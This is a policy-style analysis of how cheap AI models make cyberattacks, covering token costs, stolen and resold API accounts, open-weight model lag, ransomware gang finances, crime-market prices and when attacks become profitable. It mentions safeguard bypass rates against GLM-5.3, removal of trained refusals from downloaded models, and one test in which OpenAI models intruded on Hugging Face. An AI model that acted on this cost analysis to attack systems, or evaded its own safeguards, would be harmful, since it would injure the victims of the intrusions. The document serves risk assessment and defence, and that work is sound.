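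Zero Energy compares attack costs directly, though only for two models. The median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. With the mix of tokens in the table above, lower token prices alone would have cut the cost to about $250. The rest of the saving implies that the newer model used about a third fewer tokens.

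## How attackers get access to capable models

A model's list price matters only to attackers who can get a model that will carry out the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168, but AISI tested it with its hacking safeguards switched off. OpenAI leaves those safeguards on in the version it sells to the public, so an ordinary customer can't buy the same result.

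Refusals have more effect on what an attacker can buy than on the price. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the Cybench puzzles rose from 9% to 87% after OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account. Spending more on an unverified account would probably have done little to close that gap.

### Ordinary and vetted accounts

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection on ordinary accounts. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses automated classifiers to look for misuse, and investigates suspicious activity afterwards. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a model that refuses more. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

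The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If an attack needed three requests in a row to get through, and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of all three getting through would fall from about 7% to 0.06%. Real attackers may do better, because an approach that works once may work again, or worse, because each failure gives OpenAI another reason to look at the account.

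Safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT had not driven criminals away by July 2026. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use those models than open-weight ones, which demand more expertise and computing power. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has come with stronger safeguards, and a more capable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has become available.

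Developers reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations through Project Glasswing. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers first and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

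Vetting keeps out some defenders as well as attackers. When the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. Vetting may also make the accounts of approved organisations more attractive to thieves.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Criminals steal other people's AI accounts and sell access to them. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes one shop that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the official price. At that discount, a 100-million-token run on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost roughly $41 to $61 instead of $102. If prices fall fivefold a year, a customer paying the official price would wait four to seven months for the same saving.

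The trade in stolen access is large. Truesec, a security company, cites an operation that involved almost 33,000 internet addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that resale services can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges. The owners of the stolen accounts get the bill, and Truesec puts the possible loss at more than $100,000 a day for a theft involving Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. The theft can also cause other damage, because AI services often connect to a company's internal systems. Sysdig, another security company, warns that buyers of stolen access may have further plans for the victim.

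A stolen account normally comes with the provider's safeguards, so the discount alone does not give the attacker a model that will hack. But the account belongs to someone else, so if the provider bans it, the victim loses the service and the attacker can buy another. Many buyers may only want cheap tokens, but Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

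### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker who uses one doesn't need a vetted or stolen account. But these models are less capable than the best closed ones. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

AISI measured the lag in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks and its cyber ranges. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest 8 usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests.

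| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed models by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in results from its cyber ranges, which simulate networks, than in results from its hacking tasks. It has few ranges, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. On one range, "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude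 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview, released two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57%.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in each pair solved every time:

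| Closed and open-weight model | 100-million-token run | Each reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and cut the cost of a reliably solved task by a factor of 2.5. If costs had fallen fivefold a year, the rate discussed earlier, they would have dropped by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, by up to twelvefold for cached input at peak hours. Even if all its prices had risen twelvefold, a task on DeepSeek would cost $3.36, about a quarter of what it cost on Opus 4.5.

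These savings apply only to work that the cheaper model can do reliably. They are also calculated from the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open-weight models followed within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

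On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Opus 4.6 had averaged about 16 steps with the same token budget, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. The lag is only three months if measured from the first complete attack, which Mythos Preview achieved in April. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, and the best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

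Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model had done by the end of 2025. But it solved no challenges on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real systems. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but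 CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

By that comparison, open-weight models took less than five months to gain the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index that combines many hacking tests. Both figures can be right, since a model may gain one dangerous skill before it catches up on average. There is no clear sign that the lag is still shrinking.

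*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, each for about $1,000 of computing, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly to build and test the setup. Spread over six versions, that is at least about $17,000 each, so the $1,000 price is available only to someone who already has the tools or attacks many versions. A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

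### Renting or running an open-weight model

An attacker can buy tokens from a company that hosts the model, or run a private copy on rented or purchased chips. Memory is the obstacle to running a private copy. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI stored each parameter in one byte, so the model alone takes up about 700 gigabytes.

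An Nvidia H200, one of the chips that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Five would barely hold the parameters and leave no room for the agent's work, so a realistic minimum is a standard server with eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 20 H200s at the same precision. It uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all of them must be in memory.

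Wei and colleagues' budget implies a rental price of up to $4.50 an hour for an H100, a slightly older chip. At that rate, eight chips cost $864 a day, which would buy about 19 runs of 100 million tokens from a host at AISI's price of $46 a run for GLM-5.2. Buying tokens is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs fewer daily runs, but a gang that keeps the server busy around the clock might do better by renting the chips.

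Buying the hardware rarely makes sense on cost alone. If an eight-chip server costs $350,000, the same money would pay for more than a year of rental or about 7,600 long runs. The owner also pays for electricity and needs someone to maintain the server.

A private copy of a model gives attackers secrecy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could transform many parts of the criminal economy at once. But hosted models currently seem to offer much of the same freedom. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any provider, including Z.ai, although they described their work as a security exercise.

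Hosts would also struggle to notice one attacker by volume. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a single hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A 100-million-token run is less than 1/400,000 of that. If hosts screened their customers more strictly, an attacker who wanted to avoid the screening would have to pay for a whole server instead of a $46 run. An organised gang could easily afford that, but many novices would lack the money or the skill.

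### Wider access and a moving lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how abilities spread. It concerns the cost of training a model. Money buys computing operations, and operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h describes how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a how much performance that computation yields. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, so the biggest investors move further ahead while others reach the level those investors had reached earlier.

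In the paper's figures for image recognition, the computation needed for the same result halved every nine months, and the computation a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, these cut the cost of the same result about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who spends a tenth as much as the leader would match the leader's current model 1.8 years later. A six-month lag would mean that followers spend about half as much as leaders, or that they have shortcuts, such as learning from the leaders' models.

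In 2026, abilities that only closed models had a few months earlier became widely available through Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Meanwhile, the leading models kept improving. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, and GPT-6 Astra then solved a cyber range that its predecessor had failed to solve.

The model fits attackers less well than developers, because attackers don't train these systems. They gain an ability on the day someone releases the weights, and pay only to run them. Pilz and colleagues recognise that releasing weights lets others skip the training cost, and that nobody can reverse a release.

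Attackers also can't simply buy access to the best model. A wealthy gang and a small-time criminal can download the same GLM-5.3. The gang can afford more attempts and longer runs, but to go beyond what open-weight models can do, it has to steal access or get it by deception. A state with its own AI developers may not face that limit. So the best-funded developers do have access to more capable models, but among criminals a bigger budget gives less of an advantage than a cost model would predict.

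Pilz and colleagues add that a lead matters less once performance approaches a ceiling. Something similar may be true of crime, since a gang that attacks poorly defended companies gains little from a model that can also break into well-defended ones.

### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders. AISI notes that an organisation can run them without sending its data to a provider, adapt them to its needs and rely on them without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw them. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's models during a test that went wrong, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

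The argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for downloaded copies, and users can remove the refusals trained into the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. Its protections included screening requests and monitoring what the model does, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave both out.

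The refusals trained into open-weight models have been inconsistent. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that critics exaggerated the danger. He had said that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a catastrophe, and that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. But after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he wrote that he was nervous about this view, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the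 expensive adjustment ahead.

A quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers need time to build tools and victims often discover intrusions late. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks beginning in September. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, which fits Lambert's prediction of acceleration, but the rise also suggests that acceleration alone can do considerable harm.

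The danger a model release adds depends on what attackers can already get. Another model at the level of GLM-5.3 would give them little, because they can already download one that capable. The first open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra would give them a great deal. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, that model will arrive between January and April 2027.

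## What attackers spend and what crime markets sell

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured test network at a typical cost of $168, and renting an eight-chip server to run an open-weight model costs up to about $864 a day. Whether these prices keep attackers from using such models depends on how much they can spend and what they can already buy from other criminals for the same money.

### Five levels of attacker

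Murray and colleagues take their five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that advises AI developers on how to stop thieves from copying their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. Each level describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
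|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
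| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND drew up these planning categories with experts so that developers could decide whom to defend against, and it calls them thresholds along a continuum. The budgets are round upper limits, not averages of what real attackers spend. Level three is especially mixed because it groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees, who may have few resources but already have access.

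At $168 per success, a level-one budget would pay for five attacks like the one on Zero Energy, and a level-three budget for almost 6,000. Even an amateur could therefore afford the tokens, but an amateur lacks a model that will carry out the attack, the infrastructure to use the model safely and a way to profit from the attack.

As computing prices fall, attacks become affordable on smaller budgets. If prices fall fivefold each year, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today will fit a level-two budget in about 2.9 years. Where the budgets of neighboring levels differ tenfold, as with levels two and one, an attack becomes affordable at the lower level about 1.4 years after it does at the higher one.

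States are much less sensitive to these prices. RAND cites a US defence budget for 2020 with at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on them. These are totals for cyber operations, not prices of single attacks. RAND also points out that states maintain exploits and use them many times. If an exploit for the Chrome browser cost $500,000 to buy or develop and a state used it against 50 targets, the exploit would cost $10,000 per target. Cheaper tokens might let a state attack more targets, but they would rarely determine whether it could afford to attack one.

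### What Conti paid its staff

The best evidence of what criminals spend comes from gangs' leaked records. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 chat messages from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. For *Money Over Morals* (2023), Gray, Cable and colleagues read the conversations around the 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak, worked out what each address was for, and added up the payments recorded on Bitcoin's public ledger.

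Conti's recorded expenses totalled $31.2 million. Salaries made up $21.9 million, and another $5.4 million went to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements. The remaining $3.8 million reimbursed staff for tools and services. Labour therefore accounted for at least 70% of the total.

The income figure, $77.9 million, is less certain. For nearly three-quarters of it, Gray and colleagues inferred from how the money moved that the payments were ransoms. Part of it also went to affiliates, outside criminals who break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. When Conti split a payment, it most often kept 20%. If it had kept only 20% of the full amount, it would have received about $16 million, half of what it spent. So either Conti kept much more of some ransoms or the study missed a lot of income, and probably both are true. The analysis firm Chainalysis put Conti's proceeds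 at $180 million for 2021 alone.

Estimates of the spending differ just as widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year* reports a security company's figure of $6 million for January 2021 to February 2022, based on 255 Bitcoin wallets. The leaked chats cover only about six more months, which can hardly explain a fivefold gap, so the choice of wallets probably explains more of it.

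Pay for individual workers is easier to establish. In one message to Conti's leader, a manager listed the monthly salaries in his part of the organisation. The last column shows each team's pay divided by its size.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
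| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| All teams | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Krebs on Security (2022) gives a similar range, $1,000 to $2,000 a month for most employees, who worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts so that someone was always on duty. Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns* reports an analysis by the security company Secureworks that found 81 people on the payroll with an average salary of $1,800. The matching headcount suggests that Secureworks used the same list, rather than confirming the figures independently. Secureworks compared the salary with about $540 a month for an average Russian household, so Conti could pay well by local standards and still get cheap labour.

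Conti's average wage of $1,806 a month is about $10 an hour for a 40-hour week. Its reverse engineers, whose work takes technical skill, earned less than $9 an hour. AI was clearly cheaper than human experts in the earlier comparison, which used British consultants' rates of $125 to $190 an hour. At Conti's average wage, the 20 hours of expert work in "The Last Ones" would cost about $210, compared with roughly $700 for a success with the newer version of Mythos Preview. The $168 that AISI paid for a typical success on Zero Energy would cover 16 hours of work at the same wage.

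This comparison understates the cost of human work. Probably few Conti employees could match the expert AISI had in mind, and the wage leaves out managers, recruitment and idle time between jobs. Conti also paid the people it valued most far more, with Gray and colleagues tracing $1.2 million to one senior manager and $470,000 to another. Still, a gang that can hire programmers at $10 an hour saves much less by switching to AI than a Western security company would.

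### Later leaks

Black Basta, another ransomware group, also ran itself like a company. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 200,000 of its internal chat logs from September 2023 to September 2024. Members ate, slept and worked in a shared office under a strict chain of command. The group reportedly extorted more than $100 million worldwide.

LockBit recruited more loosely, letting anyone who paid $777 join a junior affiliate programme. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the group's business from its management panel's database, which a hacker stole and published in May 2025. Of the 75 users in the database, LockBit had labelled 62 as "newbie" and only five as "verified".

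Few of LockBit's attacks seem to have made money. The database contains 208 negotiation chats, and in many of them the victim never replied. Castaño and colleagues found 25 different payment addresses in the chats, 19 of which had received money. The total was 6.8 bitcoins, or about $700,000 at the exchange rate the study uses. The group had also stored almost 60,000 addresses for its own income. Only 19 of these ever received a payment, although the group may have generated most of the addresses in advance.

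The average ransom has fallen too. Murray and colleagues collected figures showing that LockBit's attacks in the United States brought in about $53,000 each between January 2020 and May 2023. LockBit affiliates received around $30,000 per payout in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. The figures come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. Police also seized LockBit's systems in early 2024, so the later figures are for a damaged group. They are still a useful corrective because most accounts of criminal income concentrate on gangs at their peak.

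### How crime-as-a-service works

Crime-as-a-service is a market in which criminals sell or rent tools, access and labour to one another. According to Deloitte's *Justice Reimagined*, competition has pushed sellers to specialise, so someone who wants to extort a company can buy or rent most of what the attack requires from different sellers.

The affiliate can start by buying access to a company from an access broker, who has either obtained stolen passwords or broken in. Next, the affiliate leases ransomware from an operator, who maintains the software, a website for negotiating with victims and another for publishing the data of those who don't pay. Other sellers disguise malware so that antivirus programs don't detect it, or rent out "bulletproof" servers, whose owners ignore complaints and takedown requests. The affiliate then carries out the intrusion, usually negotiates with the victim,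 and shares the ransom with the operator. Both then have to convert the cryptocurrency into money they can spend.

The split between ransomware operators and affiliates varies. In the payments that Castaño and colleagues could trace, LockBit's operators took 19–20% and the rest went on towards the affiliate. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40%. Williams, in *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece on the economics of cybercrime, gives 30% as typical but names no source.

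Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018) estimated what it costs to run several kinds of criminal business for a month. It identified the tools and services each one needs and added up their prices on criminal forums.

| Business | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting passwords with fake login pages | $28 | $494 | $1,601 |
| Stealing data with malicious software | $183 | $723 | $2,260 |
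| Ransomware | $391 | $1,044 | $2,625 |
| Malicious software aimed at bank accounts | $321 | $1,389 | $3,534 |
| Several kinds of malicious software together | $544 | $1,691 | $3,796 |

Bulletproof hosting was among the larger expenses. A basic virtual server cost as little as $8 a month, and a dedicated server cost $200 to $800. Disguising malicious software usually cost much less, from about $12 a month. Some operators charged nothing upfront for their ransomware and took a share of the ransom instead, so a beginner could start with very little money.

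The estimates leave out labour, including the criminal's own time. They rest on advertised prices, mostly from 2017 and early 2018, and Deloitte acknowledges that it could not collect a statistically significant sample. Some figures are also inconsistent. The cheapest business costs $34 a month in the study's summary but $28 in its detailed estimates, and the "average" cost for shops that sell stolen accounts is higher than the "high" one.

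Claims about returns are weaker still. The Paypers' *Deloitte releases study on the cost of cybercrime operations* reports that the $34 business could return $25,000, and that one costing $3,800 could return up to $1 million a month. If such returns were common, newcomers would enter the market until the returns disappeared. The figures more likely describe the few criminals who succeed and leave out people like LockBit's beginners.

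Newer prices are of the same order of magnitude. LockBit charged its $777 in 2025. Williams says, again without citing sources, that start-up costs are often under $500 and that subscriptions to criminal chatbots cost roughly $200 a month. The same $200 would buy about four 100-million-token runs with GLM-5.2 from an ordinary hosting company. Crime markets now also resell accounts for closed models.

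Estimates of the damage from cybercrime are a poor guide to what attackers can spend, because criminals can do enormous damage on small budgets. Williams repeats a projection of $10.5 trillion in damage for a single year. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues found that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on preventing spam.

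### The price of a zero-day

Zero-days are the most expensive goods in these markets, and their prices are the hardest to verify. Deloitte found a seller offering a single buyer an exploit that worked through PDF files for $300,000. Exploits for business software cost $75,000 to $90,000, and one for an online-shop system cost $2,000 to $5,000. Deloitte judged that perhaps half or more of the zero-days on criminal forums were not credible, because sellers who have a real one usually avoid naming a price in public.

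Commercial brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and sell them mainly to governments, advertise much higher prices. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for exploits that break into iPhones, and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. The offers apply only to exploits that meet the broker's conditions, and the prices actually paid are secret.

Brokers pay these prices for a complete, reliable attack on a current product with all its defences in place. AI has produced exploits for far less. Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD cost $20,000, and Heelan's most expensive exploit cost about $150, though his target was only a small program.

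Broker prices could show when that difference starts to disappear. If agents learn to build complete attacks cheaply, researchers will have more to sell and prices should fall. But software makers can use the same agents to find and fix flaws, which would make the remaining flaws scarcer and more expensive. Prices could therefore stay steady even if both effects are large.

### Which services AI can replace

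AI competes with some of these sellers much more directly than with others.

| Step | Who does it now | Competition from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Access brokers, affiliates | Strong where it requires finding flaws, weaker where a stolen password is enough |
| Writing and disguising malicious software | Operators, specialist sellers | Strong |
| Moving through the network | Affiliates, salaried staff | Strong, at least in tests without defenders |
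| Setting the ransom and negotiating | Affiliates | Plausible, because much of it is reading and writing |
| Hosting | Bulletproof providers | Little |
| Publishing stolen data and keeping a reputation | Operators | Little |
| Laundering the proceeds | Launderers, exchanges | Little |

Negotiation looks easy to automate. Castaño and colleagues examined 51 of LockBit's chats and found that the attackers followed a fairly standard script. The attackers also studied the stolen files before naming a price, and quoted victims' insurance contracts and bank balances back to them. People therefore already tailor extortion to each victim by hand, as agents are forecast to do.

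The last three steps depend on things that a model can't produce by writing text or code. A bulletproof host sells its willingness to ignore the authorities. An operator sells a reputation that makes victims believe the threat, and launderers need accounts that can handle large sums. Of the eleven LockBit payments that Castaño and colleagues followed furthest, seven ended at one of two addresses belonging to cryptocurrency exchanges. AI might help someone forge the papers to open an account, but the exchange can still freeze it.

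These steps can also cost far more than the intrusion. LockBit's 20% share of a $53,000 ransom is $10,600, about 63 times the $168 cost of a typical success on Zero Energy. Even on a $5,000 ransom, its share is $1,000. An affiliate would therefore save far more by no longer needing the operator than by cutting the token bill to nothing.

### Why attackers avoid hard work

Criminals often have little use for advanced skill because easier methods still work. Allodi, Massacci and Julian Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), attribute this to the high fixed cost of developing an exploit. An attacker who already has one that works gains little from building another. Their model predicts that people who attack at scale will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. All three predictions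 held in a large dataset of real attacks.

In Black Basta's chats, the leader once shared code for exploiting a recently published flaw, and a member asked whether he had bought it. The leader had found it for free on a forum. Yoshikawa and colleagues also show the group discussing zero-days for sale, so it was willing to consider paying when no free option was good enough.

Much of the remaining work is dull. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who ran criminal services and found that they spent their days on maintenance and administration, much as legitimate system administrators do. Some burned out from boredom and shut their services down. Gray and colleagues found that Conti's work centred on mundane infrastructure tasks, and that its most important members were the managers who paid salaries and approved expenses. The Nightly's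 *Conti leaks* describes an employee who wrote to the chief executive because someone had forgotten to pay for a web domain, which had probably broken part of the group's network of infected computers.

AI could change these habits in two ways. It lowers the fixed cost of an exploit, so attackers might take up new flaws sooner, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest. It can also do the tedious work that bores people. But a cheap new exploit is worth little to an attacker whose old one still works. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses, which fits that pattern.

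Criminals already did not need to be experts, because they could rent ransomware for a share of the proceeds or hire a reverse engineer for less than $9 an hour. For a gang like Conti, AI may help less by saving wages than by avoiding the trouble of employing people. Conti advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and hid the nature of the work from some recruits, who wondered why they had to be paid in cryptocurrency. Any employee might also talk to the police or leak the gang's chats. A gang does not need to hide the nature of the work from an AI agent, although the company that hosts the agent may keep records.

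People who could never have recruited a team stand to gain more. Ten employees at Conti's average salary would cost about $72,000 for four months, which is cheap for a syndicate but 72 times the budget of a level-one attacker. That attacker could already rent the ransomware. If an agent can do even part of the team's work for a few hundred dollars, the attacker also gets labour they could not afford before.

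## Which attacks become profitable

Cheaper computing changes whom criminals attack only where it makes an unprofitable attack profitable. An attack that a criminal can afford may still lose money. A gang that spends $168 on tokens to break into a company loses that money if it finds nothing there that anyone will pay for.

### What a flaw is worth

For attackers who want money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, reduce the decision to one formula:

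value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

The cost of working out how to attack a program depends little on how many people use it, because the attacker has to understand the code either way. Software with 10,000 users may be easier to break than software with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular products, even though these are the best protected. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who spends only $1,000 upfront needs several thousand potential victims to expect a profit.

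An attacker might reach 200 of a program's 1,000 users before someone fixes a flaw in it. If those 200 bring in an average of $1 each, the attack earns $200. An attacker who pays an expert $5,000 to find the flaw loses $4,800, while one who spends $50 on an AI agent to find it makes $150. The table shows how many victims an attacker needs to break even.

| Cost of finding and exploiting the flaw | $0.15 per victim | $1 per victim | $10 per victim |
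|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 33,333 | 5,000 | 500 |
| $500 | 3,333 | 500 | 50 |
| $50 | 333 | 50 | 5 |

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in developed countries. An attacker who only resold access therefore earned roughly 15 cents per computer.

### Little-used software

Carlini and colleagues expect that as finding flaws gets cheaper, attackers will move into software that few people use, where perhaps nobody has looked for flaws before. To test this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The computing cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

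The researchers judged this still too expensive. Companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for a report of a similar flaw, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people would be worth far less to an attacker. The $90 also excludes the time the researchers spent checking reports by hand. At 15 minutes per report, checking would take 13.5 hours and cost about $135 at the wages Conti paid, or at least $1,700 at a British consultant's rates.

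Both costs have probably fallen since. If prices fell fivefold a year, $90 in May 2025 would be about $7 by late 2026. Agents like the ones Heelan tested can also write a working exploit, which confirms the flaw without a person having to check it. At $7 per flaw, an extension with 500 reachable users would be worth attacking if the attacker made more than 1.4 cents per user.

A flaw can be worth more to an attacker than the software's number of users suggests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that neglected components, such as embedded devices and niche web services, can give an attacker an inconspicuous way into a larger system. For example, an extension with 40 users is a valuable target if one of them manages a bank's computers.

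Small organisations may lose their protection in the same way. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a 50-person software company that expert attackers leave alone because they have richer targets, not because its defences are good. The article has no cost figures, but the figures given earlier show the size of the change. If one victim in 20 pays, an intrusion that takes $2,500 of an expert's time breaks even at an average ransom of $50,000, while one that costs $168 in tokens breaks even at about $3,400.

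### Attacks tailored to each victim

The second shift that Carlini and colleagues predict is from generic ransomware to extortion based on what a model finds in each victim's files, which would raise the profit per victim. They tested this kind of search on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, but about 30% were wrong. A model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong, for $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was worth the extra cost if a password would sell for more than 40 cents.

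Some secrets can't be found with a keyword search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred from one employee's correspondence that he was having an affair. Processing everyone's email this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 per person. Most people's email contains nothing so damaging, so the few usable secrets would have to bring in enough money to cover the whole cost. The experiment also couldn't show whether anyone would pay to keep such a secret from getting out.

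Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are good enough for this work, because an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. That is true when failures are cheap and fairly rare, but when most attempts fail, the failures can cost more than the successes bring in.

### Why most vulnerable people escape

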